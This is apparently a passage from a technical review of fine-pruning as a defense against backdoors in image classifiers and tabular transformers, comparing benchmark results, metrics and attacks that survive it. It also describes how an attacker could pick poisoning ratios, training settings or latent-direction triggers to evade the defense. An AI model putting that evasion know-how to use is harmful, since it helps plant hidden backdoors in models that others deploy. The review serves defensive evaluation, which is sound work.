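For each case, Liu and colleagues give one clean accuracy and one attack success rate, with no measure of spread. As far as they report, every number comes from one poisoned network and one run of each defense. *SoK* reports ten runs of each defense on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, using a data set of 100 image classes and a poisoning ratio of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. That experiment did not include fine-pruning. Differences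 of 50 points, as on speech, are probably too large to be due to chance in a single run, but the gap between 41.9% and 36.6% on the pruning-aware traffic signs could easily be chance.

The data descriptions list training and test inputs but no separate validation set, so the inputs used to guide pruning may also have been used to measure final accuracy. That would slightly inflate the results. Liu and colleagues also did not test fine-pruning on a network without a backdoor, although a user who suspects every network she receives will mostly be applying it to clean ones.

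The strongest reason for caution comes from two papers by the same research group. Garg co-authored *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, and all three of the original authors contributed to *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a new defense and compared it with fine-pruning. Both papers include the sunglasses backdoor on the YouTube faces and a Post-it backdoor on German traffic signs, this time targeted at a single class. The starting figures are identical, so the two papers probably used the same backdoored networks. The cells again give clean accuracy, then attack success, in percent.

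| Backdoored network | No defense | Fine-pruning in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* | Fine-pruning in *NNoculation* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, sunglasses | 97.89 / 99.98 | 97.18 / 95.97 | 91.40 / 30.12 |
| Traffic signs, Post-it | 95.46 / 99.82 | 94.58 / 99.69 | 92.25 / 24.12 |

Neither paper reproduced the 2018 face result, in which attack success fell to 0% with no loss of accuracy. In one paper, fine-pruning kept most of the accuracy but left the backdoor working. In the other, by Veldanda and colleagues, it lowered accuracy more, and the attack still succeeded on about a quarter to a third of inputs. The results most likely differ because the two papers pruned different amounts of the network. Veldanda and colleagues report that they tuned the competing defenses as well as they could.

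Veldanda and colleagues trace the problem to pruning's premise that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean inputs. In several of their backdoored networks, clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons, and pruning them reduced accuracy, which retraining could not restore. The pruning-aware attack produces this overlap on purpose, but here it arose unintentionally. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* attributes it to training choices, but these may not explain all of it, since Veldanda and colleagues also list an architecture other than DeepID for their face networks. Whatever the cause, an attacker who controls training could try several settings and return the network whose backdoor best survives fine-pruning.

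## How later benchmarks scored fine-pruning

Independent groups began testing fine-pruning within a year of its publication. When Wang and colleagues wrote *Neural Cleanse*, they knew of only two backdoor defenses that anyone had evaluated, including fine-pruning. Their GTSRB network lost performance rapidly when they applied it, but they gave no figures. They describe the method only as deleting neurons, so they may have skipped fine-tuning, which could have recovered some of the accuracy.

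One possible explanation is the network's size. Its last convolutional layer has 128 channels for 43 classes of sign, or about three per class, so it may have few channels that it can lose without harm. The traffic-sign network in the 2018 paper had 256 channels in that layer for only three classes, or about 85 per class.

### Fine-tuning without pruning in 2019

Wang and colleagues measured fine-tuning alone in more detail. They trained each of their six backdoored networks for one epoch on clean images, using 10% of the original training set (or all of it for PubFig, which is small). Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in percent.

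| Backdoored network | Before | After one epoch on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.54 / 99.90 | 97.38 / 93.37 |
| GTSRB | 96.51 / 97.40 | 92.02 / 95.69 |
| YouTube Face | 97.50 / 97.20 | 97.80 / 95.10 |
| PubFig | 95.69 / 97.03 | 97.69 / 93.30 |
| Trojan Square | 70.80 / 99.90 | 79.50 / 10.91 |
| Trojan Watermark | 71.40 / 97.60 | 79.50 / 0.00 |

The four backdoors from poisoned data survived almost intact, while the two Trojan backdoors largely or wholly disappeared. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojan attack depends on a few retuned neurons, which clean training can easily reset, whereas poisoned training changes every layer and is harder to undo.

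The YouTube Face network is the closest match to the 2018 experiments, with the same DeepID architecture and the same number of people to recognize, 1,283, from the same collection of videos. Fine-tuning alone had completely removed Liu and colleagues' face backdoor, but here the attack still succeeded 95.10% of the time. Wang and colleagues used a small white square instead of sunglasses and stopped after one epoch, whereas Liu and colleagues continued until the network stopped improving. Either difference could account for the gap. The 2018 face result therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning alone is enough for face recognizers.

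### TrojanZoo

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built *TrojanZoo*, an open-source platform that runs 8 attacks against 14 defenses on image classifiers. They classify fine-pruning as model sanitization, along with adversarial retraining, which trains the network further on deliberately perturbed inputs. They found that these defenses work against a variety of attacks but significantly reduce accuracy.

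The drop was smaller in the 2018 paper, at most 0.2 points. The amount of clean data may be part of the reason, since a pruned network needs clean data to recover. The library's documentation gives a default of 50 clean images, far fewer than Liu and colleagues had, but Pang and colleagues may have used a different number in their experiments.

The choice of attacks also affects the score. TrojanZoo includes the Trojan attack, which picks a trigger that excites the neurons pruning targets, those that clean inputs rarely activate. It also includes Latent Backdoor, which is designed to survive fine-tuning, and adversarial backdoor embedding, which trains the classifier until a second network cannot tell its internal features for triggered inputs from those for clean ones. This last attack has much the same aim as the pruning-aware attack of 2018. Pang and colleagues report that attackers who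 adapt to a defense can often evade it if it is used alone, so an average over attacks that don't adapt overstates how well the defense works.

### The settings in BackdoorBench

Several results in the earlier sections, including those of Zhu and colleagues, come from experiments with BackdoorBench. Its 2022 edition tests eight attacks against nine defenses on five architectures, four data sets and five poisoning ratios, for 8,000 evaluations. The attacks are BadNets, Blended, LF, Input-aware, the clean-label attack, SIG, SSBA and WaNet. SIG adds a faint wave pattern to images of the target class and keeps their labels, SSBA hides a string in each image using a pattern that differs from image to image, and WaNet slightly warps the image.

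The 2022 supplement by Wu and colleagues specifies the conditions for fine-pruning. They differ from the original ones in several ways.

| Setting | 2018 paper | BackdoorBench, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | faces, spoken digits, traffic signs | four image data sets with 10 to 200 classes |
| Share of poisoned training data | about 14%, 9% and 50% | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% |
| Clean data for the defender | a separate validation set | 5% of the training set |
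| Pruning stops | after clean accuracy falls by 4% | after it falls by 10% of its original value |
| Fine-tuning | until the network stops improving | 100 epochs, or 200 on Tiny ImageNet |
| Attacker | ordinary and pruning-aware | eight published attacks with fixed settings |

The 5% share gives the defender 2,500 clean images on CIFAR-10, or 250 per class. The defender gets fewer images per class on data sets with more classes, about 46 on GTSRB and 25 on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Fine-tuning has to use only these images to repair the damage from pruning.

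The looser tolerance increases that damage. A network with 93% clean accuracy can fall to about 84% before pruning stops, compared with about 89% under the 2018 rule. Pruning also removes more neurons, which gives it a better chance of reaching the backdoor but leaves fine-tuning with more accuracy to recover.

Wu and colleagues kept settings fixed across experiments rather than searching for the best ones each time. They used the original paper's recommended values where it gave them, and otherwise looked for values that roughly reproduced the published results. They argue that a separate search for every case would be unfair, because a defender has no rule for finding the best values and a method's sensitivity to its settings should count against it. Fixed settings suit fine-pruning, since its user can't see the attack success rate and so can't use it to tune the tolerance.

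Each attack also uses only one set of training choices, so the benchmark doesn't test how fine-pruning performs when the attacker trains the network differently, the weakness that *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* identified.

Randomness in training is a smaller concern. The 8,000 evaluations all use one random seed, but Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on poisoning ratios with five seeds. The curves kept nearly the same shape, and results for most methods varied little between runs. The two exceptions they discuss are ABL, which tries to isolate poisoned images during training, and Neural Cleanse, whose success depends on whether it detects the backdoor.

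### How strong the attacks are without a defense

A defense can look successful because the attack was weak. The supplement reports results before any defense is applied for PreAct-ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, where a network trained without a backdoor reaches 93.65% accuracy.

| Poisoning ratio | Poisoned images | BadNets: clean accuracy | BadNets: attack success | Blended: clean accuracy | Blended: attack success |
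|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 93.61% | 1.23% | 93.80% | 56.11% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 93.76% | 50.06% | 93.68% | 93.30% |
| 1% | 500 | 93.14% | 74.73% | 93.76% | 94.88% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 92.64% | 88.74% | 93.67% | 99.62% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 91.32% | 95.03% | 93.47% | 99.92% |

At a poisoning ratio of 0.1%, BadNets does not really plant a backdoor, so any defense will appear to have removed it. Blended works more than half the time with only 50 altered images and nearly always with 250, and it barely changes clean accuracy at any ratio. At low ratios, Blended is therefore a much harder test than BadNets.

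Trigger size also affects attack success. Wu and colleagues trained BadNets networks with square patches from one to five pixels wide. Without a defense, attack success rose from 64.61% for a single pixel to 97.87% for the largest patch. A published score for BadNets therefore applies only to the patch size and poisoning ratio tested.

### What pruning adds to fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues run ordinary fine-tuning on the same 2,500 clean images and for the same 100 epochs as the fine-tuning stage of fine-pruning, so their benchmark is well suited to measuring what pruning contributes.

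The best evidence comes from the comparison by Zhu and colleagues at a 10% ratio, described earlier. Pruning before fine-tuning helped greatly against Blended, Input-aware and LF, made almost no difference against BadNets, and did harm on the clean-label attack. In this comparison, a user who didn't know which attack she faced would do better to prune first, but she would run a serious risk if the poisoning was clean-label.

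That advantage is not stable across experiments. Wei and colleagues used the same benchmark, data set and architecture, but measured an attack success rate for Blended after fine-pruning that was 91 percentage points higher. Differences between defenses are often much smaller than that, so a ranking from one paper is weak evidence of how fine-pruning compares with other defenses.

Wu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning responds similarly to the attacker's choice of poisoning ratio with or without pruning, and they examined this pattern more closely in a later edition.

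### Attack success rises and then falls with more poison

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe an expanded edition of *BackdoorBench* with code for 20 attacks and 32 defenses. They test 12 of these attacks against 16 defenses on four data sets and four architectures (PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny and the Vision Transformer ViT-B/16). With the same five poisoning ratios, they report 11,492 evaluations.

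Wu and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, under fine-pruning and three other defenses that rely on fine-tuning, attack success first rises with the poisoning ratio and then falls sharply. An attack with more poisoned images can therefore be easier to remove, contrary to what one would expect. The 2022 edition had already shown such curves on several architectures.

Part of the rise occurs because the undefended attack also gets stronger. The fall is more surprising, and Wu and colleagues studied it using the clean-label attack and ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning barely changed the neurons' average activations on triggered images at a ratio of 5%, but changed them a lot at 10%. Before any fine-tuning, the backdoored network classified the defender's clean images with 99% accuracy at the 5% ratio and 92% at 10%. They suggest that a network that already classifies these images correctly has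 little to learn from them, so its weights hardly move, while a network that gets some of them wrong changes more and loses the backdoor.

This fits the small gradients that Zhu and colleagues measured. It also supports the idea that pruning helps fine-tuning by creating errors. A network pruned until its accuracy has fallen by 10% is similar to one that never fitted the clean images well.

The clean-label attack is an unusual case to base the explanation on, however. It alters only images of the target class, and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so altering 10% of the 50,000 training images would leave the network no unaltered examples of that class. That would account for most of the missing accuracy. SIG, the other clean-label attack, shows the same loss in the 2022 supplement, where the undefended networks had about 84.5% clean accuracy, roughly nine points below normal.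 Fine-tuning must then teach the network to recognize a class it has only seen with the trigger, which directly weakens the link between the trigger and that class.

The evidence from the other attacks is weaker. Blended networks lose almost no accuracy between ratios of 5% and 10%, so by this explanation fine-tuning should not remove their backdoor at 10%, and in Zhu and colleagues' comparison it did not. BadNets networks lose a little over a point, and fine-tuning did remove their backdoor. Both results fit the explanation, but two attacks are too few to establish a rule.

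Fine-pruning can be easier to apply successfully when 10% of the training data is poisoned than when 1% or 5% is, even though the undefended attack is stronger at 10%. The three attacks in the 2018 paper poisoned between 9% and 50% of the training data. A high ratio does not guarantee that the defense succeeds, since the traffic-sign attack, at 50%, survived fine-tuning alone. But an attacker who controls the training can choose a ratio below 9%, which the 2018 paper did not test.

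### Neurons that respond to the trigger in different networks

The 2024 edition also reports a backdoor activation ratio for each layer, which is relevant to whether pruning can work in a given architecture. Wu and colleagues used a set of images, half clean and half triggered, and found the ones that activated each neuron most. They then calculated what share of those images carried the trigger. A layer's ratio is the highest share among its neurons. A ratio of 1 means that, for at least one neuron, all of those images carried the trigger.

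The ratio varied a great deal in VGG19-BN and was sometimes very low even in the last layers, which fine-pruning targets. It was much more stable in PreAct-ResNet18 and ConvNeXt-tiny. Unlike VGG19-BN, these two networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Wu and colleagues think these connections may amplify the backdoor on its way through the network.

A low ratio means no single neuron in the layer responds specifically to the trigger, so there is no obvious neuron to prune. It can also mean that the attack hardly worked, and the ratios closely followed the attack success rates. A high ratio does not guarantee that fine-pruning will work, because a neuron may respond most strongly to triggered images and still be active on clean ones.

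### The defense effectiveness rate

To compare defenses in one number, Wu and colleagues use the defense effectiveness rate (DER), which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2023:

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔC) + 1] / 2

Here ΔASR is the attack success rate before the defense minus the rate after it, and ΔC is the same difference for clean accuracy. The score lies between 0 and 1. A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a score above 0.5 means attack success fell by more than clean accuracy did.

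For the original speech attack in the 2018 paper, fine-pruning cut attack success from 77.0% to 2.0% and clean accuracy from 99.0% to 98.8%. The calculation is:

DER = [(0.770 − 0.020) − (0.990 − 0.988) + 1] / 2 = (0.750 − 0.002 + 1) / 2 = 0.874

The attack worked only 77% of the time before the defense, so the highest possible score is (0.77 + 1) / 2 = 0.885 rather than 1. A defense would get that score by reducing the attack's success rate to zero without lowering accuracy on clean inputs. Applying the same formula to Liu and colleagues' other results gives the following scores, each listed with its maximum.

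| System | Attack | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | original | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spoken digits | original | 0.668 | 0.874 | 0.885 |
| Traffic signs | original | 0.535 | 0.852 | 0.996 |
| Faces | pruning-aware | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Spoken digits | pruning-aware | 0.630 | 0.889 | 0.890 |
| Traffic signs | pruning-aware | 0.740 | 0.767 | 0.950 |

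(The traffic-sign rows use the 2018 paper's formula for untargeted attack success.)

Fine-pruning scores about the same on the original speech and traffic-sign attacks, at 0.874 and 0.852, even though it almost eliminates the speech attack and the traffic-sign attack still succeeds 28.8% of the time. The scores are similar because the two attacks differed in strength before fine-pruning, which makes an average over such attacks hard to interpret. In the most extreme case, the BadNets network with 50 poisoned images, the highest possible score is only 0.506.

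DER is closely related to the utility that Liu and colleagues defined as clean accuracy minus attack success. When a defense lowers both quantities, DER equals (1 + the gain in utility) / 2. In the speech network, utility rose from 0.220 to 0.968, so DER is (1 + 0.748) / 2 = 0.874. When a defense improves clean accuracy, utility counts the improvement but DER does not, because its formula sets a negative ΔC to zero. Fine-pruning therefore gets no credit for the 2.4 points of accuracy it added to the traffic-sign network. For the same reason, DER does not penalize a defense that increases attack success.

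DER also weights clean accuracy and attack success equally, so it can hide severe damage to a network. The 2022 supplement reports that ordinary fine-tuning of a Vision Transformer with a BadNets backdoor cut attack success from 94.11% to 8.81%, but also cut clean accuracy from 94.58% to 42.00%. The DER was 0.664, almost the same as the 0.668 for fine-tuning the 2018 speech network. That network kept its full accuracy of 99.0%, but the attack still succeeded 43.5% of the time. The Vision Transformer is too inaccurate to use and the speech network is still dangerous, so neither defense was moderately successful.

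That transformer result is directly relevant to fine-pruning, whose second stage uses the same fine-tuning settings. Clean accuracy fell to between 33% and 46% on five of the six attacks that Wu and colleagues tested, and only the Input-aware network kept most of its accuracy, at 89.56%. Settings that work for convolutional networks evidently need changing for transformers. The supplement reports results for fine-tuning, Neural Cleanse and ABL on this architecture, but not for fine-pruning.

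### Correct answers on triggered inputs

The 2024 edition also reports robust accuracy and adds a second score based on it, the robust improvement rate (RIR):

RIR = [max(0, ΔR) − max(0, ΔC) + 1] / 2

Here ΔR is the rise in accuracy on triggered inputs. The 2018 paper reports enough data to calculate RIR only for traffic signs. Fine-pruning raised accuracy on stickered signs from 0.8% to 62.2% under the original attack, which gives an RIR of 0.807, compared with a DER of 0.852.

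Across all the defenses, Wu and colleagues found that correct predictions on triggered images are harder to restore on data sets with more classes. The share of triggered images that received neither the attacker's label nor the correct one was smallest on CIFAR-10, larger on GTSRB, larger again on CIFAR-100 and largest on Tiny ImageNet. Most defenses also had much lower DER scores on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three. By this standard, recovery was easy on the 2018 traffic-sign task, which had three classes.

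Benchmarks normally test a network with exactly the trigger used in training. In the 2022 supplement, Wu and colleagues showed that an undefended network trained on a faint Blended trigger, mixed in at 10%, also responds to the same pattern at 20% or 30%. If a backdoor weakened by fine-pruning behaves the same way, an attacker could regain some of the lost success by strengthening the trigger, and the usual attack success rate would understate the remaining risk.

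### Fine-pruning against newer defenses

Researchers have proposed dozens of newer defenses that they say improve on fine-pruning. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues tested such claims independently in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024). They ran 16 methods for removing backdoors against eight attacks in 122,236 experiments, covering three data sets, four architectures and three poisoning ratios. They gave the defender the trained network and a small set of clean images, as in the 2018 threat model.

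The methods' performance varied considerably across settings. Most of the newer methods did not substantially improve on two influential older ones in either overall performance or consistency. No other pruning method had a better median result than fine-pruning.

This is partly at odds with the 2022 edition of BackdoorBench, where Wu and Wang's sensitivity-based pruning did well against every attack on CIFAR-10. The two findings are compatible if such methods win in favourable settings and lose elsewhere. The 2022 supplement contains an example. With a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues varied the cutoff that decides which neurons this method deletes:

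| Cutoff | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| no defense | 91.32% | 95.03% |
| 0.2 | 86.93% | 8.09% |
| 0.3 | 87.46% | 2.87% |
| 0.4 | 85.37% | 1.20% |
| 0.5 | 80.17% | 0.43% |
| 0.6 | 70.27% | 0.07% |

The method removes this backdoor at any of these cutoffs, but accuracy drops by anywhere from about 4 to 21 points. Wu and Wang had reported that any cutoff between 0.2 and 0.5 kept accuracy high. The 2024 edition of BackdoorBench also found that the settings of three newer pruning methods, including this one, had very strong effects on both accuracy and attack success. A defender cannot choose the best setting without the trigger, so the median over many settings is a fairer guide to the results she will get than the best score in a paper.

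This result is only weak evidence that fine-pruning works well, because the newer methods it matches may fail in the same cases. The wide variation that Dunnett and colleagues found suggests that users should expect some backdoors to survive whichever method they pick.

The 2025 review *SoK*, which covers 183 defense papers, lists outdated attacks, easy data sets and weak threat models among the field's common problems. It concludes that current practice may substantially overestimate how well defenses work. Fine-pruning is a common baseline, so researchers proposing a new defense usually want to beat it, and they choose its tolerance setting, its clean data and the attacks it faces. *SoK* did not include fine-pruning in its own experiments, so it provides no new score to compare with theirs.

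### Losses that average accuracy hides

All of the measures so far average clean accuracy over every class. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) separates this average from what it calls benign-performance preservation, which is whether each class keeps the accuracy it had before the repair. It measures the loss for each class and reports the worst-hit class and the classes with the largest losses. Repaired networks that scored well on attack success and overall accuracy could still have large losses in particular classes. The worst-hit class was not systematically the attacker's target, and the number and identity of the affected classes varied between repairs.

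Fine-pruning is vulnerable to this problem because its stopping rule uses average accuracy. In a network with ten equally common classes, accuracy on one class can fall from 93% to 63% while the average drops by only 3 points, which is within the 2018 tolerance. In the 2018 face network, with 1,283 people, a loss of 4 points could leave the network unable to recognize 51 of them at all.

The ranking makes such uneven losses more likely because a neuron that responds strongly to only one class can have a low average activation. Pruning may then remove it early, which harms the class that depends on it but barely changes the network's average accuracy.

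Fine-tuning can repair this if the clean data includes enough examples of the affected class. Recovery is less certain with 25 images per class, as in BackdoorBench's CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet experiments. Average accuracy can also rise without the affected class recovering. Liu and colleagues report only an average gain of 2.4 points on the 2018 traffic signs, which could in principle combine a 10-point loss on one of the three classes with gains of 8.6 points on each of the other two.

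Unlike the attack success rate, the defender can measure this loss by comparing the accuracy of each class on her labelled clean inputs before and after the repair. She needs enough inputs per class to distinguish a small real loss from chance. The 2018 face data had ten test images per person, too few for this because a single new mistake would lower that person's accuracy by 10 points.

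## Attacks, architectures and data on which fine-pruning fails

Fine-pruning can fail at every step. The ranking may lead the defender to remove neurons that clean inputs need before removing the backdoor neurons, or the backdoor may bypass the pruned layer. The defender's clean data may differ from the network's training data. Even if the repaired network passes every test, an altered trigger may still activate a remaining backdoor. Researchers have reported problems of each kind, though some experiments test only one of the two stages, pruning or fine-tuning.

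### Triggers that depend on the image

Each of the three backdoors in the 2018 paper used one fixed trigger. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, used a different trigger for every image. With matching triggers, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on both CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. A trigger made for one image rarely works on another. With mismatched triggers, the network still correctly classified 88.16% of the photographs and 96.80% of the signs.

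*WaNet* (2021), by the same two researchers, uses a slight warp of the whole image as the trigger instead of a pattern. When 40 people viewed a mixture of original and altered traffic signs, they misjudged 28% of them, compared with at most 7.7% for four earlier attacks. *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) lets the attacker pick any target class at the moment of use. With a poisoning ratio of 10%, this attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on four image data sets.

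All three papers include a test called fine-pruning, in which the researchers ranked neurons by their response to clean images, removed them in that order and plotted clean accuracy and attack success along the way. For the image-dependent patterns and the warp, clean accuracy was never much higher than attack success, at any stage of pruning or on any data set. For the attack with a free choice of target, Doan and colleagues found that attack success fell considerably less than clean accuracy at every pruning ratio. Pruning was therefore worse than doing nothing against this attack, as measured by the 2018 paper's utility score (clean accuracy minus attack success).

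Nguyen and Tran offer a likely reason. Their network has to match the trigger to the image content, so both influence its output equally. Matching them requires the neurons that recognize the content, and clean images keep those neurons active. Letting the attacker choose any target class probably also takes up more of a layer, since the trigger has to indicate which class, and Tiny ImageNet has 200. The pruning curves fit this explanation but cannot confirm it, because they do not show what individual neurons do.

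### What a pruning curve leaves out

None of the three tests includes fine-tuning after pruning. A pruning curve can show that ranking neurons by dormancy gives the defender no good place to stop pruning. That matters to anyone who relies on pruning alone, but it provides little evidence about the full method, which removed the pruning-aware backdoors on faces and speech after pruning alone had failed.

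In the 2023 comparison by Zhu, Wei and colleagues, pruning alone left a backdoor with image-dependent triggers intact, but fine-tuning afterwards removed most of it. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* and *WaNet* both conclude from their pruning curves that mitigation is "impossible", but a pruning test is not enough to support that conclusion.

The curves also lack a control. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, all three papers used PreAct-ResNet18, and in the 2023 comparison, pruning alone failed on that architecture even against BadNets, which uses a simple fixed patch. An attack that survives pruning there may do so because of the network rather than the trigger. The curves showed the same failure on handwritten digits, which is better evidence that the trigger matters. Those networks were small and had plain convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, like the networks of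 2018.

### Residual connections and batch normalization

A residual network, unlike AlexNet, has no single layer through which all information about the image must pass. Each of its blocks computes some function F of its input x and adds the result to the input:

y = x + F(x)

In a residual network, the last block outputs x + F(x). If the defender prunes channel k from the last convolutional layer, she removes the k-th part of F(x), but the shortcut still delivers xₖ. Suppose an earlier block detects the trigger and sets xₖ to 6, and the last block adds 2. Pruning reduces the signal from 8 to 6, which may still be enough for the network to predict the attacker's class. To remove the signal, the defender would have to prune channel k after the addition or in several blocks.

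The ranking is also less clear in the pre-activation version of the architecture. Normalization and the ReLU come before each convolution, so the convolution's output enters the sum without passing through a ReLU. This output can be negative and is almost never exactly zero, so "dormant" has no natural meaning for it, and the ranking depends on how the defender scores it.

Batch normalization adds a problem with the deletion itself. For a channel whose convolution outputs z, the normalization layer returns

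γ × (z − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the channel's typical mean and spread, and γ and β are learned. If the defender "deletes" a channel by setting its filter to zero, z becomes 0, but the formula still returns β − γμ/σ. With μ = −1, σ = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0.2, the next layer receives 0.7 on every input. This constant carries no information about the trigger, but it shifts the sums in the next layer and can lower clean accuracy, so that a defender with a fixed tolerance stops too early. The fixed gate of zero in *Poison-then-Hide* avoids this if it comes after the normalization.

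These arguments explain how pruning could fail in a residual network, but not how often each effect is responsible. Pruning alone may have failed in the 2023 comparison because the backdoor signal travels along the shortcuts, or because the backdoor neurons rank too high to be pruned.

### Transformers

Transformers differ even more from the networks fine-pruning was designed for. Each block has an attention part, which passes information between positions in the input, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running sum, as in a residual network. The feed-forward neurons are the closest equivalent to the channels of a convolutional layer, but attention and the running sum can still carry the trigger's signal even if a defender deletes most of those neurons.

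Many transformers also replace the ReLU with a smoother function. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, note that modern networks increasingly use such functions to avoid neurons that get stuck at zero. A common one is GELU:

GELU(z) = z × Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. When the weighted sum z is −1, ReLU returns 0 with a slope of 0, whereas GELU returns about −0.16 with a slope of about −0.08. This weakens the 2018 case for pruning because hardly any neuron is strictly dormant, and fine-tuning can change the neurons that clean inputs barely use, since their gradients are no longer zero.

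The most detailed test of the full method on transformers uses tabular data instead of images. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) attacked two transformers designed for such data, FT-Transformer and SAINT, by altering 2% of the training records. They then removed up to 90% of the neurons in all the feed-forward layers, as well as neurons in SAINT's second-to-last layer, and fine-tuned for five epochs. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in percent.

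| Data set (classes) | FT-Transformer, before | FT-Transformer, after | SAINT, before | SAINT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (2) | 86.35 / 99.62 | 85.28 / 25.43 | 85.74 / 93.38 | 87.90 / 84.34 |
| Bank marketing (2) | 86.43 / 99.91 | 80.92 / 23.29 | 85.85 / 100 | 86.94 / 99.96 |
| Credit card fraud (2) | 99.95 / 99.98 | 99.95 / 0.15 | 99.94 / 99.87 | 99.95 / 91.49 |
| Higgs boson (2) | 83.96 / 100 | 77.24 / 63.99 | 80.64 / 99.95 | 78.89 / 77.67 |
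| Forest cover (7) | 96.28 / 100 | 79.34 / 98.74 | 96.73 / 99.97 | 90.55 / 65.50 |
| Poker hands (10) | 99.96 / 99.90 | 67.55 / 74.91 | 99.99 / 100 | 99.96 / 66.41 |

Fine-pruning clearly weakened the attack in three of the twelve cases, all on FT-Transformer. In the other nine, the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time. For FT-Transformer on the census and bank data, fine-pruning worked slightly better than the remaining attack success rates of 25% and 23% suggest. These datasets have only two classes, so any misclassified record from the non-target class counts as a successful attack. The repaired networks misclassify 15% and 19% of clean records, so ordinary errors probably account for part of the remaining attack success.

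Tajalli and colleagues suggest that complicated data sets need more of the feed-forward neurons, so clean and backdoor behaviour overlap, while a simple two-class task needs only a few. This fits FT-Transformer, where the defense worked on three of the four two-class data sets and failed on all the others. It doesn't fit SAINT, where attack success was lowest on forest cover and poker hands, the only data sets with more than two classes, and highest on the small bank data set. Attack success on the same data often differs between the two transformers, by as much as 91 points on credit card fraud, so the architecture seems to matter at least as much as the task.

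Fine-tuning alone may instead explain the credit card result. Only about 0.2% of the records are fraudulent, and fraud was the attacker's target class. Fine-tuning on such data almost never rewards the model for predicting fraud, which may have weakened the link between the trigger and that prediction. Tajalli and colleagues do not report results for pruning or fine-tuning alone, so the experiment cannot show which stage was responsible.

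Pruning a fixed 90% of neurons is also much harsher than using a stopping rule based on accuracy. Even after fine-tuning, FT-Transformer lost 17 points of accuracy on forest cover and 32 on poker hands. A defender following the 2018 rule would have stopped pruning much earlier and kept more accuracy, but the table does not show what would then have happened to the backdoor.

### Backdoors along directions the network already uses

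Eggen and colleagues' attack uses a direction in a network's internal activations that clean training has already created, whereas ordinary poisoning adds something to the network. For example, a network that tells deer from horses must represent them differently, and the difference between the two representations is such a direction. The attack strengthens the network's response along this direction, and the trigger pushes images of one class along it until the network assigns them to the other. The attack changes only the weights of the output layer, which fine-pruning's pruning stage leaves unchanged.

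One study tested fine-pruning on ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, with ten runs for each of 16 pairs of classes. Pruning stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 5%. Afterwards, the attack still succeeded between 44% and 100% of the time, and at least 89% of the time in 12 of the 16 cases. The table shows five cases across this range, and its third column gives the share of triggered images that a network without the backdoor also assigned to the target class.

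| Network and images | Source and target class | No backdoor | Backdoor, before pruning | Backdoor, after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, blood cells | basophil → eosinophil | 19% | 96% | 100% |
| ResNet18, blood cells | erythroblast → basophil | 49% | 90% | 66% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ship → truck | 33% | 93% | 93% |
| Vision Transformer, blood cells | lymphocyte → monocyte | 25% | 98% | 44% |
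| Vision Transformer, tissue | fat → background | 96% | 100% | 100% |

No repair can be expected to push attack success far below the value in the third column. In the tissue case, the trigger fools a clean network 96% of the time, so it works mostly as an adversarial example and there is almost no backdoor to remove. In the lymphocyte case, the backdoor added 73 points to the trigger's effect and pruning removed 54 of them, so pruning did better there than one would think from the 44% alone. In the ship case, pruning removed none of the 60 points that the backdoor had added.

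Eggen and colleagues also ran both stages together, with five epochs of fine-tuning after pruning. They present the results as curves and conclude that no defense they tried removed the backdoor without making the network unusable. They don't say which layer they pruned. This kind of backdoor is hard to remove by fine-pruning at any layer, because the neurons that carry it are the same ones that separate two real classes. Pruning them would make the network worse at recognizing those classes, and fine-tuning on clean data favors keeping them.

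### Clean data that is scarce or comes from elsewhere

A small clean set can spoil the ranking, because a neuron that fires on a fraction p of clean inputs appears strictly dormant in a sample of n inputs with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A neuron that responds to one clean image in a hundred has about a 60% chance of being inactive on all of 50 images, the default in TrojanZoo, but only a 0.7% chance of being inactive on all of 500. *TARE* found that fine-tuning is also less able to restore accuracy when data is scarce.

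A clean set can also be large enough but come from an unsuitable source. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the clean set at 5% of the size of the training data and varied its source. They compared clean images from the network's own training set, unseen images of the same kind, images with altered brightness, images from generative models and, for CIFAR-10, images from a different collection. They used seven attacks and seven defenses, and ran each experiment five times. The defenses included plain fine-tuning and Wu and Wang's pruning method, but not fine-pruning.

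Every defense preserved clean accuracy best when it used images from the training set, while altered, generated and external images lowered it significantly. Wei and colleagues found that methods based on fine-tuning lost the most clean accuracy, because they change the weights more than pruning methods do. Fine-pruning is presumably affected too, since its second stage is fine-tuning.

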